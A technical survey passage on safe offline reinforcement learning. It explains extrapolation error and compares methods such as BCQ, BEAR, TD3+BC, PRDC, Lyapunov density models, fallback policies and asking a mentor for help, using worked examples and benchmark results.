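*Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a review that takes account of 2026 treatment guidelines, reaches a similar conclusion. It judges starting vasopressors early to be safe, but reports that two adequately powered randomised trials found no improvement in survival when doctors did this for all patients. *Septischer Schock*, published in Deutsches Ärzteblatt in November 2026, also reports that earlier use of vasopressin, one of these drugs, does not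 reduce deaths from septic shock.

These trials do not refute the AI Clinician, because they tested one rule for everyone and the system adjusts its advice to each patient. The review suggests that some patients with very low blood pressure may benefit from early vasopressors. But it attributes the conflicting results of observational studies mainly to differences in how ill the patients were and in how researchers defined early treatment. The differences in illness are a form of confounding that could also mislead a system trained on hospital records.

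Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to another treatment, steroids, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. They used hospital records to learn doses and tested the result on a second database. Their keywords include conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates of untried actions instead of setting a minimum count. Like the AI Clinician's original evaluation, the study was retrospective, so no patient was treated on the system's advice.

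## Learning the restriction from data and softening it

Counting recorded uses works when a system chooses among a few doses or thrust settings. A robot that can move any distance rarely makes exactly the same move twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one. For such systems, researchers train a neural network to estimate which actions are usual in each state, or they replace the ban on unrecorded actions with a penalty for distance from the recorded actions. Most of these researchers wanted more accurate Q-values rather than fewer accidents, so their results provide only limited evidence about safety.

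### Extrapolation error

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that a learner gives to state-action pairs it has not seen. Suppose the ledge robot's record contains moves of 2 m and 3 m from a distance of 6 m, with Q-values of −3 and −2. A straight line through these two points gives a 7 m move a Q-value of +2. A positive value is impossible because every move earns −1, and a 7 m move would take the robot over the ledge. A neural network fits a curve instead of a line, but nothing in its training makes the curve correct at 7 m.

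The error then spreads to other states. The recorded 4 m move from 10 m leads to 6 m, so its target should be −1 + (−2) = −3 if the robot keeps to recorded moves. Standard Q-learning uses the highest Q-value at 6 m, even if no one has tried that action, so the target becomes −1 + 2 = 1.

A learner that can act will correct such a mistake when it tries the overrated action and sees the poor result, but an offline learner cannot try the action. More data of the same kind may not help either. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a standard algorithm on expert data for a simulated running robot. The algorithm's actual scores were negative while its Q-values were large and positive, and adding samples did not fix the mismatch.

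Missing data is one cause. Fujimoto and colleagues add that in a noisy environment, recorded outcomes may not occur in their true proportions. Training also gives most weight to the pairs that are most common in the record, and the new policy may choose others.

Methods that use similarity directly can make the same error. One example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Choosing a₁ in s₀ earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The data contain one use of the best action in each state, a₁ in s₀ and a₀ in s₁. An older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, values an action by averaging over its recorded uses, giving more weight to those in closer states. Since each action has only one recorded use, that use gets all the weight, however distant its state. With γ = 0.9, the method values a₁ at 5.26 and a₀ at 4.74 in both states. The agent therefore always chooses a₁, even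 in s₁, where it earns nothing. A similarity threshold smaller than the distance between the two states would have prevented this.

To see how much damage the error does in practice, they trained DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, to control a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. The algorithm could not act and had to learn from one of three records:

- everything that an earlier learner did over a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to make the record varied
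- the steps of another DDPG learner that was training at the same time, so that both learnt from the same data
- a million steps by a trained expert.

The offline learner did much worse than the behaviour policy with all three records. The result for simultaneous training is the most striking, because both learners used the same algorithm and data, and only one chose the actions in that data. With expert data, the offline learner soon began to select actions that the expert did not take, and its Q-values grew without limit.

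### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Their remedy is *batch-constrained Q-learning*, or BCQ. In its simplest form, the program keeps a table of Q-values and repeatedly picks a recorded step, consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. It then updates the table by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], with (s′, a′) in the record

where α is the learning rate. The only change from standard Q-learning is the condition on a′. This is the ledge rule with a similarity threshold of zero, applied while the system learns. It removes the 7 m move from the calculation, so the target for the 4 m move is −3 again.

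Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this works in a deterministic environment with a finite number of states. The record must be *coherent*, meaning that every next state in it also appears with a recorded action, unless the task ended there. A record of complete runs meets this condition. The program can then calculate without extrapolation error the value of any policy that uses only recorded pairs, and it finds the best such policy. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

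BCQ can do better by joining parts of different runs. Suppose the ledge robot once went from 10 m to 6 m in a single move and then needed four moves of 1 m to finish. On another run, it reached 6 m in two moves of 2 m and finished with moves of 3 m and 1 m. BCQ can combine the start of the first run with the end of the second and finish in three moves, where the original runs took five and four. *Expert or not?* (2025) gives this ability as the reason to prefer offline reinforcement learning to plain copying when a record mixes expert and irrelevant behaviour.

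The proof depends on determinism, because in a deterministic environment one example of an action shows everything the action can do. If the environment is noisy, learning an exact value may require infinitely many examples.

### BCQ with neural networks

A table is no use when states and actions vary continuously. The version of BCQ for such problems replaces the list of recorded actions with a *generator*, a neural network that learns to produce actions similar to those recorded in a given state. It works as follows:

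1. The program trains the generator on the record.
2. For each next state s′, it draws ten actions from the generator.
3. Another network adjusts each action by at most Φ, in the direction that raises its Q-value.
4. Two Q-networks rate each adjusted action. The action's score is 0.75 times the lower rating plus 0.25 times the higher one, and the best of the ten scores goes into the learning target.
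5. When the finished system acts, it again draws ten actions, adjusts them and takes the one that the first Q-network rates highest.

The uneven weights in step 4 penalise actions for which the networks' estimates differ, which tends to happen where data are scarce. If the networks give a familiar action scores of 5 and 5 and an unfamiliar one 2 and 10, the unfamiliar action has the higher plain average, 6 to 5, but the familiar one has the higher weighted score, 5 to 4.

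The designer can make the system more or less adaptive by changing Φ and the number of draws. With Φ = 0 and a single draw, BCQ copies the behaviour policy. With a very large Φ and many draws, it becomes ordinary Q-learning.

BCQ still restricts the system after training, because every action starts from the generator. But it has no similarity threshold and no fallback, so the generator produces ten actions even for a state unlike any on record, and the system takes one of them.

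Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on simulated robots, using the same three kinds of record and a fourth made of flawed demonstrations. In the flawed record, an expert acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every test, though plain copying did best with pure expert data. When they increased Φ on expert data, scores fell and the Q-values became less stable, which supports their view that BCQ succeeded because of the restriction.

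They also tried to do without a generator by training four or ten Q-networks and a policy that preferred actions on which the networks agreed. The Q-values became stable, but the policy did not keep to the expert's actions and scored worse than BCQ. With slightly different settings, BCQ's own Q-values sometimes became unstable late in training.

The same problem affects systems that choose from a short list of actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested algorithms on several Atari games, using data from a single behaviour policy. Existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions outperformed them all.

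### Matching the record or staying within it

Many records mix good and bad actions. Suppose a robot in a corridor has to reach the right-hand end. Of the 100 moves recorded at its current position, 99 went one step left (−1) and only one went one step right (+1), which is the correct move.

A *distribution constraint* is another name for the density constraint described earlier, which takes account of how often the behaviour policy chose each action. TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built by adding one term to an existing algorithm called TD3, is a simple example. It trains the policy π to maximise the average, over all recorded pairs (s, a), of

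λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first term rewards actions with high Q-values, and the second penalises the squared difference from the recorded action. In the corridor, the average penalty is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 for always moving left and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 for always moving right. Moving right therefore scores higher overall only if its Q-value exceeds that of moving left by more than 3.92/λ.

The weight λ equals a constant α divided by the average size of the Q-values. With α = 2.5, the Q-value of moving right must therefore exceed that of moving left by about 1.6 times that average. Because of this scaling, a general inflation of Q-values doesn't overwhelm the penalty, but one extreme overestimate still can.

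TD3+BC also rescales every reading to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the record. Fujimoto and Gu report that it matched the best methods then available in less than half the computing time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a simple, strong baseline.

A support constraint instead lets the new policy use an action with any frequency, provided the behaviour policy gives that action at least a minimum probability p. With p at 0.5%, the system can make either move in the corridor, and it can always move right if that has the higher Q-value. With p at 5%, it cannot move right. SPIBB's count threshold is similar, but it depends on how many times an action was used, not on its share of the total.

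*ReDS* illustrates the difference with drivers. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, so a policy should follow the data closely there. When joining a motorway, some drivers merge quickly and safely, while many hesitate or merge dangerously. A distribution constraint keeps the policy equally close to the data in both situations, although the policy should be free to choose the good merges. A support constraint allows that choice, but it also permits the dangerous merges if they are common enough, and the policy can then rely only on the Q-values to avoid them.

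Kumar and colleagues developed the support constraint into an algorithm called BEAR. They also derived a limit on how far a restricted policy can fall short of the best possible one. In slightly simplified form, the shortfall is at most

γ C δ / (1 − γ)² + b / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the error in the Q-values at each update, C measures how far the permitted policies can take the system from the recorded states, and b is the loss per step from forbidding the best actions. Permitting more actions raises C and lowers b, so the best restriction lies between copying and complete freedom. The formula's bound is too large to be a useful guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, an error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 99.

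The behaviour policy is usually unknown, so BEAR compares a few actions drawn from the new policy with a few from the record instead of applying the minimum probability directly. It measures the difference with a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) and keeps the average below 0.05. In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, MMD depended mostly on which actions occurred and little on how often, as long as the samples were small. Samples of four or five actions worked best.

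"Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction" compared the methods on records from random, partly trained and near-optimal policies. With partly trained policies, which the paper describes as the most realistic case, BEAR clearly beat BCQ, whose scores stayed close to those of plain copying. A likely reason is that BCQ draws only ten actions at a time. An action that makes up 1% of the record has about a 10% chance of being among them, so BCQ rarely evaluates it.

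BCQ also did badly on random data, although Fujimoto and colleagues had found that it could learn from 5,000 random steps. Their tests used a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, which are simple enough for random actions to cover most situations. Unrestricted learning often did well on random data. This fits the extrapolation error explanation, because a random policy leaves few actions untried. BEAR was the only method that learnt well from both random and near-optimal data, but its performance sometimes declined during long training runs.

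### Pulling the policy towards the nearest recorded pair

Distribution and support constraints both ask what the behaviour policy did in the present state. Ran, Li and colleagues instead let the policy borrow actions from neighbouring states. Their method, PRDC, is the *dataset constraint* of *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. When the policy proposes action a in state s, the program measures the distance to the nearest recorded pair (ŝ, â):

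d(s, a) = min √[ β² ‖s − ŝ‖² + ‖a − â‖² ]

Here β is the weight on differences in state. Suppose the policy proposes action 3 in state 5, and the record holds the state-action pairs (4, 3) and (5, 1). The pair (4, 3) has the same action but a state that differs by 1, so its distance is β. The pair (5, 1) has the same state but an action that differs by 2, so its distance is 2.

| β | Distance to (4, 3) | Distance to (5, 1) | Effect on the proposed action |
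|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | stays at 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | moves towards 1 |

The result also depends on the proposal. With β = 1, the program pulls any proposal above 2.25 towards 3 and any below 2.25 towards 1, so the network's early proposals can affect which precedent it ends up following.

The same arithmetic can lead to an accident. If the ledge robot is 3 m from the edge and the record holds (4, 3) and (3, 1), the distances are again β and 2. With β = 1, the penalty leaves a proposed 3 m move unchanged, and the robot reaches the edge. With β = 4, the penalty pulls the proposal towards the operator's 1 m move. A large β makes the method more like plain copying, while a β near zero allows almost any action that appears somewhere in the record.

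To train the policy, the program minimises the average over recorded states of

d(s, π(s)) − λ Q(s, π(s))

with λ scaled as in TD3+BC. Each training step uses a sample of 256 recorded transitions. The program first updates two Q-networks, using the lower of their estimates for the next state. It then finds the nearest recorded pair for each proposed action and adjusts the policy.

Comparing every proposal with every recorded pair would be slow, so the program stores the record in a *KD-tree*. The tree repeatedly splits the data in two along one reading at a time, so a search can skip most of the record. The average search time grows with the logarithm of the record's size, so doubling the record adds only about one level to the tree. On one Hopper record, PRDC ran faster than conservative Q-learning. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that the search could still be slow for very large records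 or for images.

### What the two bounds assume

Ran and colleagues prove two bounds, both of which require that d(s, π(s)) is at most some number e in every state. The first also assumes that Q-values and the behaviour policy change smoothly, with Lipschitz constants K_Q and K_μ. It states that

|Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, μ(s))| ≤ [ (K_μ + 2)/β + 1 ] K_Q e

where μ(s) is any action that the behaviour policy might take in state s. With K_μ = 1, K_Q = 5, β = 2 and e = 0.1, the two Q-values differ by at most 1.25. Since a network's estimates tend to be accurate for the behaviour policy's own actions, they should also be fairly accurate for the new policy's actions.

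The second bound limits how much total reward the policy loses compared with the best possible policy:

|J(π*) − J(π)| ≤ [ C K_P R / (1 − γ) ] × [ (1 + K_μ/β) e + e* ]

J is the expected total reward, π* the best policy, R the largest reward and C a constant. K_P limits how sharply the next state's probabilities can change with the action. The term e* is the largest difference between the best action and the behaviour policy's action in any state, so the guarantee is weak if the record comes from a poor policy.

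These assumptions are hard to meet because training reduces the average distance over recorded states, whereas the bounds require a limit on the distance in every state. At 8 m from the ledge, where the nearest recorded states are 2 m away, the distance is at least 2β whatever the robot does. The bounds therefore guarantee little in unknown states, where a guarantee would be most useful.

The smoothness assumption also conflicts with records that mix good and bad actions. As the proof uses it, the behaviour policy must always take the same action in a given state. If e is 0, the first bound even implies that all recorded actions in a state have the same Q-value. That is false in the corridor, where moving right is better than moving left. PRDC can still work on such records, but the theorem does not explain why.

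Even where the assumptions hold, the bounds concern value estimates and reward, not harm. A policy can satisfy both bounds and still break a vase if the reward does not count the broken vase. PRDC and TD3+BC also do not check actions after training ends. A designer could add a check that calculates d(s, a) before each action and switches to a fallback when the value is too large.

### Test results

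Ran and colleagues compared three of the methods in a corridor with positions from 0 to 100. The agent started at the left, could move up to one unit per step and earned a reward only at the right-hand end, which it had to reach within 105 steps. A method succeeded if its policy reached the end in all 50 test runs.

| Recorded moves | BEAR | TD3+BC | PRDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% right, at every position | success | success | success |
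| 50% right, at odd positions only | failure | success | success |
| 1% right, at odd positions only | failure | failure | success |
| 1% right at odd positions, all left at even positions | failure | failure | success |

TD3+BC always moved left on the record with 1% right moves, as expected from the size of its penalty. BEAR's failure on the evenly mixed record is more surprising, because both moves were well within the support. Its policy produced actions close to 0, the average of −1 and +1, so it hardly moved, even though the record contained no examples of standing still.

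The cause lies in BEAR's substitute for a true support constraint. The squared discrepancy between samples x and y is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

where k is a measure of similarity that falls as two actions move apart. If k is a bell curve with a width of 2, always standing still has a squared discrepancy of about 0.04 from the evenly mixed record, while always moving right has one of about 0.20. The statistic therefore treats an action that nobody took as closer to the record than one that made up half of it. A restriction that can make this mistake does not reliably keep a system to actions with a precedent.

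PRDC succeeded because its distance ignores frequency. A single recorded move to the right makes the distance 0, however many moves to the left were recorded. At even positions, where the record had no moves to the right, the policy copied them from neighboring positions. This helps in a corridor where every position is alike, but it would be dangerous if one of the even positions had a hole to its right. Ignoring frequency also means that one careless action in a hundred counts as much as the other 99. Count thresholds address this weakness.

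The corridor was designed to favour borrowing, so the shared benchmark D4RL is a fairer test. It contains records for simulated robots and uses the same 0-to-100 scale as Dadashi and colleagues. Each score in the table is an average of published scores, either over three walking robots or over four small and medium mazes for a four-legged robot.

| Source of the record | Plain copying | BCQ | BEAR | TD3+BC | PRDC |
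|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 2.3 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| Partly trained policy | 56.9 | 58.8 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 83.0 |
| Training history of that policy | 26.9 | 48.6 | 28.5 | 62.4 | 82.4 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | 71.7 | 93.5 | 50.7 | 99.6 | 105.0 |
| Mazes | 30.2 | 35.0 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 87.6 |

PRDC had the best score on 13 of 18 tasks, including two larger mazes that the table leaves out. The record for the mazes contains many partial routes, and using actions from nearby positions seems to help the policy connect these routes.

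BEAR scored well below plain copying on records that combined partly trained and expert policies, even though its freedom to ignore the worse actions should help most there. On records from partly trained policies, it did no better than BCQ. The idea of a support constraint may still be sound, since the fault could lie in BEAR's approximation of it, which can fail in the way the corridor example shows.

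Part of PRDC's lead may come from tuning. Ran and colleagues set α to 40 for one walking robot and 2.5 for the other two, and they changed both α and β between mazes. Choosing such settings usually takes trials in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Fujimoto and Gu make the same complaint about earlier methods that need many adjustments.

On Hopper data from a partly trained policy, β values of 1, 2 and 5 worked well, while 0.1 and 1,000 did not. On random data, smaller values did better, because copying a random policy is of little use. Averaging the actions of the two or four nearest pairs, instead of using only the nearest one, barely helped and made training less stable. Ran and colleagues suspect that the extra neighbours included poor actions.

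They also tracked four other methods early in training and found that scores rose as the policies' average distance from the record fell. They suggest that staying close to the record keeps the Q-values accurate. The pattern fits that explanation, but it could also come from the policies learning to copy a reasonably good record, which would both raise the score and reduce the distance.

Average scores can also hide bad episodes. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy ten times and compared its worst episode with its average. Policies trained by trial and error performed consistently, but those trained offline, including TD3+BC's, varied widely. Results also depended on when training stopped. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies generalise poorly to states missing from the record, and they question whether such methods are ready for safety-critical use.

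### A behaviour policy that stays within a safe set

None of these methods assumes that the record is free of accidents. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) starts from a behaviour policy that is supposed to keep the system within a *safe set* of states. The policy need not be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the system to learn from them. Designers can build it by training a network to imitate a trusted controller, or by training it on a record after removing every run that visits an unsafe state.

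The program then learns Q-values with the target

r + γ λ ln Σ π_b(a′|s′) exp( Q(s′, a′) / λ )

where the sum covers all actions and π_b is a slightly smoothed version of the behaviour policy. Smoothing gives every action at least a small probability, which the mathematics requires. Actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes add little to the sum unless their Q-values are high compared with λ. The best policy under this target chooses each action with a probability proportional to

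π_b(a|s) × exp( Q(s, a) / λ )

This is a soft restriction, so a high enough Q-value can outweigh a low probability. Suppose that from 6 m, the ledge robot's behaviour policy moves 2 m and 3 m equally often and never moves 7 m. Smoothing might give the 7 m move a probability of 1%. The two recorded moves have Q-values of −3 and −2, while the untried 7 m move keeps its starting value of 0. With λ = 1, the formula gives this fatal move a probability of about 10%. Lim and colleagues note that the smoothed policy never collects data, so smoothing adds no danger during training, but it can affect the policy that training produces.

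Their first test avoided this problem because an untried action with a Q-value of 0 looks worthless when the only reward is +1 at the goal. The test used FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice. Both their method and standard Q-learning improved on the behaviour policy without visiting a hole in training. Their method learnt faster, varied less between runs and gave lower values to positions near the holes.

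The method assumes the safe set but does not enforce it. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a policy learnt from safe data may still give some probability to unsafe states, and that their approach allows a small chance of visiting them.

Their other test compared their method with older constraints on CartPole, a task in which the system moves a cart to keep a pole upright for 500 steps. They counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe and trained every method with the same behaviour policies. When the cart could only move left or right, their method reached the best possible score, while most of the others, including BCQ, learnt poorly or were unstable. When the force could vary continuously and the behaviour policy imitated a hand-built controller, BCQ and TD3+BC scored about as well as the new method. But the new method's Q-values were more accurate, and at similar scores it let the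 pole tilt no further than they did.

When the force varied continuously and the behaviour policy was learned from recorded data, the new method became too cautious and scored poorly, and its Q-values were no longer accurate. Some of the older methods did better because they extrapolated beyond the data. Lim and colleagues blame errors in the learned behaviour policy and describe the result as a trade-off between safety and performance. CartPole is a simple task with only four readings, and they leave more complex environments to future work.

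## Leaving the recorded situations: drift, fallback and asking for help

A system that takes only familiar actions can still reach unfamiliar states. Suppose the ledge robot's wheels slip, so that every move falls 0.6 m short. Starting at 10 m, the robot copies the operator's 4 m move and stops at 6.6 m, which is within the 1 m threshold of the recorded 6 m. It then copies the 3 m move and stops at 4.2 m. Each slip was smaller than the threshold, but together they have left the robot 1.2 m from the nearest recorded state, which is at 3 m, so it is now in an unfamiliar state.

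### How errors accumulate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how costly this drift can become for a system that copies an expert. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the copy chooses a wrong action with an average probability of ε. (The symbol stands for an error rate here, not for a distance.) The expected total cost J then satisfies

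J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square appears because a single error can take the copy to a state the expert never visited. The error rate does not cover such states, so the bound assumes the copy performs as badly as possible at every remaining step.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the expected number of errors along the expert's path is 0.1, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10. An error can spoil the step where it occurs and every step after it, so an error at the first step can spoil all 100. If errors are equally likely at every step, the worst case is 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5. It reaches 10 when all the risk of error falls on the first step. Doubling the length of the task doubles the expected number of errors but quadruples the bound, to 40.

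In many tasks, errors do less harm than this. If the copy could always get back to the expert's path within three steps, the extra loss over 100 steps would be about 0.3. The loss therefore depends as much on how long a system stays away from the recorded situations as on how often it leaves them.

### Checking where an action leads

One remedy is to forbid even familiar actions if they lead away from the record. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a density model, a neural network that estimates how common each state-action pair is in the record. Permitting every action whose density P(s, a) is at least some minimum c is not enough, because a common action can lead to a state where every available action is rare.

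They construct an example of this failure with seven positions in a row, numbered from −3 to 3. The system starts at 0 and earns more for moving right than for moving left.

| Position | Recorded actions | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one step left, one step right | 1/8 each |
| −1 and −2 | one step left | 1/8 at each position |
| 1 and 2 | one step right | 1/8 at each position |
| −3 | stay | 1/8 |
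| 3 | 100 different actions | 1/800 each |

With a minimum of 1/8, the system may move either way from 0, and the reward is higher for moving right. At 1 and 2 the only recorded action is to continue right, and at 3 no action meets the minimum. A controller that plans three moves ahead does not detect the problem, because all three moves are common. Planning four moves ahead would reveal it here, but Kang and her co-authors prove that for any fixed planning distance, there is a record on which it fails. They add that planners of this kind often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead, about 1/150 of the length of the task.

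A *Lyapunov density model* rates an action by the rarest state-action pair that the system would have to pass through from then on, assuming it chose its later actions as well as possible:

G(s, a) = min over later actions of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The term −log P is large when a pair is rare. In the example, moving left from 0 has a G of −log(1/8), about 2.1, and moving right has a G of −log(1/800), about 6.7. The controller permits an action only if G is at most −log c, also about 2.1, so it moves left. After any permitted action, at least one permitted action is available next, so if G is correct, the system can stay among familiar pairs indefinitely. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controller can keep a system close to a target.

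To compute G, the program starts with E(s, a) = −log P(s, a) and repeatedly applies

G(s, a) ← max { E(s, a), γ min G(s′, a′) }

This resembles Q-learning, but it tracks the worst point on a route instead of the total reward. With γ = 1, the first pass raises the value to 6.7 for moving right from position 2. The second pass does the same for position 1, and the third for position 0. For larger problems, Kang and colleagues train neural networks on the recorded transitions, with an extra term that discourages low values of G for untried actions.

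A discount factor below 1 makes the mathematics easier but weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and a minimum density of 0.125, the guaranteed density after 100 steps falls to about 0.003, even if the networks make no errors.

A competent operator's record also gives the learner more freedom than a record of random actions, because it includes actions that bring the system back. In one illustration, the system spirals away from a central point unless something steers it back. With a record of random actions, the system could remain at a high density only in a very small region near the centre, whereas with a record from a noisy controller that steered towards the centre, most of the high-density region remained available.

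The researchers tested the method on simulations of a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a diabetic patient whose glucose level the system had to control. In each case, a planner used a model of the environment learnt from a fixed record. The Lyapunov density model gave better results on all three tasks than a plain density limit or a limit based on disagreement between several learnt models. With no restriction, the planner rarely succeeded. These comparisons used the best threshold for each method, which a designer could not know without trials.

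The hopping robot fell over with a loose threshold and hopped to its goal with a moderate one. With a strict threshold it stood still, which kept it close to the recorded situations but did not move it toward its goal.

The low failure rates in the experiments are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Kang and her co-authors used failures as a sign that the system had left the recorded states, because those states were mostly free of failures. If the record had contained many crashes, the model would have treated crashing as familiar. The method also assumes a deterministic environment that still behaves as it did when the record was made, so it cannot account for wheels that start to slip later, and a system that uses it still needs a fallback.

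### Handing control to a baseline policy

PI-SRL's sudden switch to the baseline policy can come too late, so the policy reuse method of García and Fernández makes the change gradual. If d is the distance to the nearest recorded state and θ is the similarity threshold, the baseline policy chooses the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[k(d/θ − 1) + 1]))

Their paper prints the formula with the final 1 subtracted, but their description of the curve requires adding it, as above. The parameter k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 6, the baseline policy acts 12% of the time at half the threshold distance, 73% at the threshold and 98% at one and a half times that distance. The rest of the time, the system copies the nearest case with a small random change, as in PI-SRL.

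The baseline policy therefore starts to take over while the system is still in known states. But at the threshold, the learner has a 27% chance of trying its own action. Without the added 1 in the formula, this chance would be 50%. In helicopter tests with k = 12, adding the 1 reduced the number of unknown states in which the learner acted on its own from about 122 to 47 per episode of 6,000 steps.

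With k at 1, 3 or 6, the helicopter did not crash in ten runs of 5,000 episodes each. At k = 6, it also earned about as much reward as PI-SRL, which did crash. Crashes returned at k = 12, where the curve is close to PI-SRL's sudden switch. Bankruptcies in the business simulator followed the same pattern. Lower values of k reduced the reward because the system relied more on a mediocre policy.

These results depend on a baseline policy that can bring the system back from wherever the learner has taken it. When García and Fernández used baseline policies that crashed, policy reuse also led to crashes, though far fewer than PI-SRL and fewer than the baseline policies alone.

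### Repeating a past rescue

When no baseline policy is available, a system can reuse actions that once got it out of similar trouble. Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021), in *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, present a method that works as follows:

1. The program measures danger on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (failure), for example from the distance to the nearest obstacle. A value of 0.5 or more counts as dangerous.
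2. Whenever an action brings the danger below 0.5, the program stores that action with a description of the state and the reward.
3. After each episode, it sorts the stored states into clusters.
4. In a new dangerous state, it looks up the matching cluster. If the learner's proposed action is among the stored actions, the system takes it. Otherwise it takes the stored action that earned the highest reward.

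They added this method to two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO. The version of PPO in the table below already included an adjustable penalty for breaking safety limits. The figures are total failures during training, scaled so that the worst method tested on each task has a value of 1.00.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with stored rescues | PPO with penalty | PPO with penalty and stored rescues |
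|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Push a box among hazards | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Avoid moving traps | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Push a block without toppling it | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Turn an egg without crushing it | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Stored rescues reduced failures in every comparison except one, where they made no difference. But after training, one version of the method still had a failure rate of 0.45 on the first task and 0.10 when pushing the block.

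The method assumes that the system can measure danger before it fails and that a single action is enough to escape. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that one step may be too few in complex situations, and that the system may have no time to react if it recognises danger too late. The record of rescues starts empty, so the system has to get into danger before it can learn how to get out. Because the lookup has no distance limit, even a state unlike any earlier danger falls into some cluster, and the system may copy a rescue that does not fit.

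### Stopping

A system can stop without knowing the right action, but stopping is not always safe. The ledge robot can stop and wait, but a helicopter in the air cannot, and a doctor who withholds treatment from a patient with sepsis may be making the most dangerous choice available.

Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) on letting language models quit a task. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that required tools, and another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. When the instructions only mentioned that the model could quit, the average safety score rose by 0.17 and helpfulness fell by 0.01. When the instructions told the model to quit if it could not rule out harm or lacked necessary information, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03.

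The models chose when to quit without comparing the situation with recorded ones. Plaut also points out that the test did not include a general safety reminder that left out quitting. The improvement may therefore come from being reminded about safety rather than from the option to quit.

Plaut's agenda also summarises a theoretical result by Liaw and Plaut (2026) for a system that can either follow its learnt policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0, while acting in an unfamiliar state can do great harm. The system tries its policy only within a certain distance of the situations it knows. In the long run, its average reward approaches that of the best possible choices. The result assumes that rewards change smoothly with distance and that each state arrives independently of earlier actions. The second assumption excludes cases such as a helicopter that is already falling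 when the system decides to abstain.

### Why a system may need help

A system that learns only by trying actions cannot always avoid disaster. Suppose it faces two untried actions, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and nothing it has seen distinguishes them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. No learning method can guarantee the right choice without further assumptions. The system must be able to recover from errors, know something about the environment beforehand or get help.

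A learning system can sometimes get help after an error. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognise and avoid states from which they could not recover alone, such as when an arm has pushed an object off a table. If a robot entered such a state anyway, it asked for help. The method needed less training data and fewer interventions than existing ones. Help after an error is useful only when someone can undo the error, for example by putting the object back on the table, and not when the damage is lasting, as in a helicopter crash.

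*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a system that, at each step, either acts on its own or first asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. The payoff μ(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s avoids a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The system tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all steps. Small risks that barely lower an average can greatly lower a product. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99.9% at each step, the chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps is only 37%.

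The system never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

### The local generalisation assumption

To use an answer in more than one state, the system needs some link between states. If m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, *local generalisation* requires a fixed number L such that, for any two states s and t,

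|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(t))| ≤ L × ‖s − t‖

In words, using the mentor's action from a nearby state is almost as safe as using the right action for the present one. If L is 0.02 per metre and the mentor's action for the present state is certain to be safe, an action borrowed from a state 0.5 m away has at most a 1% risk of catastrophe. This bound makes precise the premise behind any restriction to actions from similar situations.

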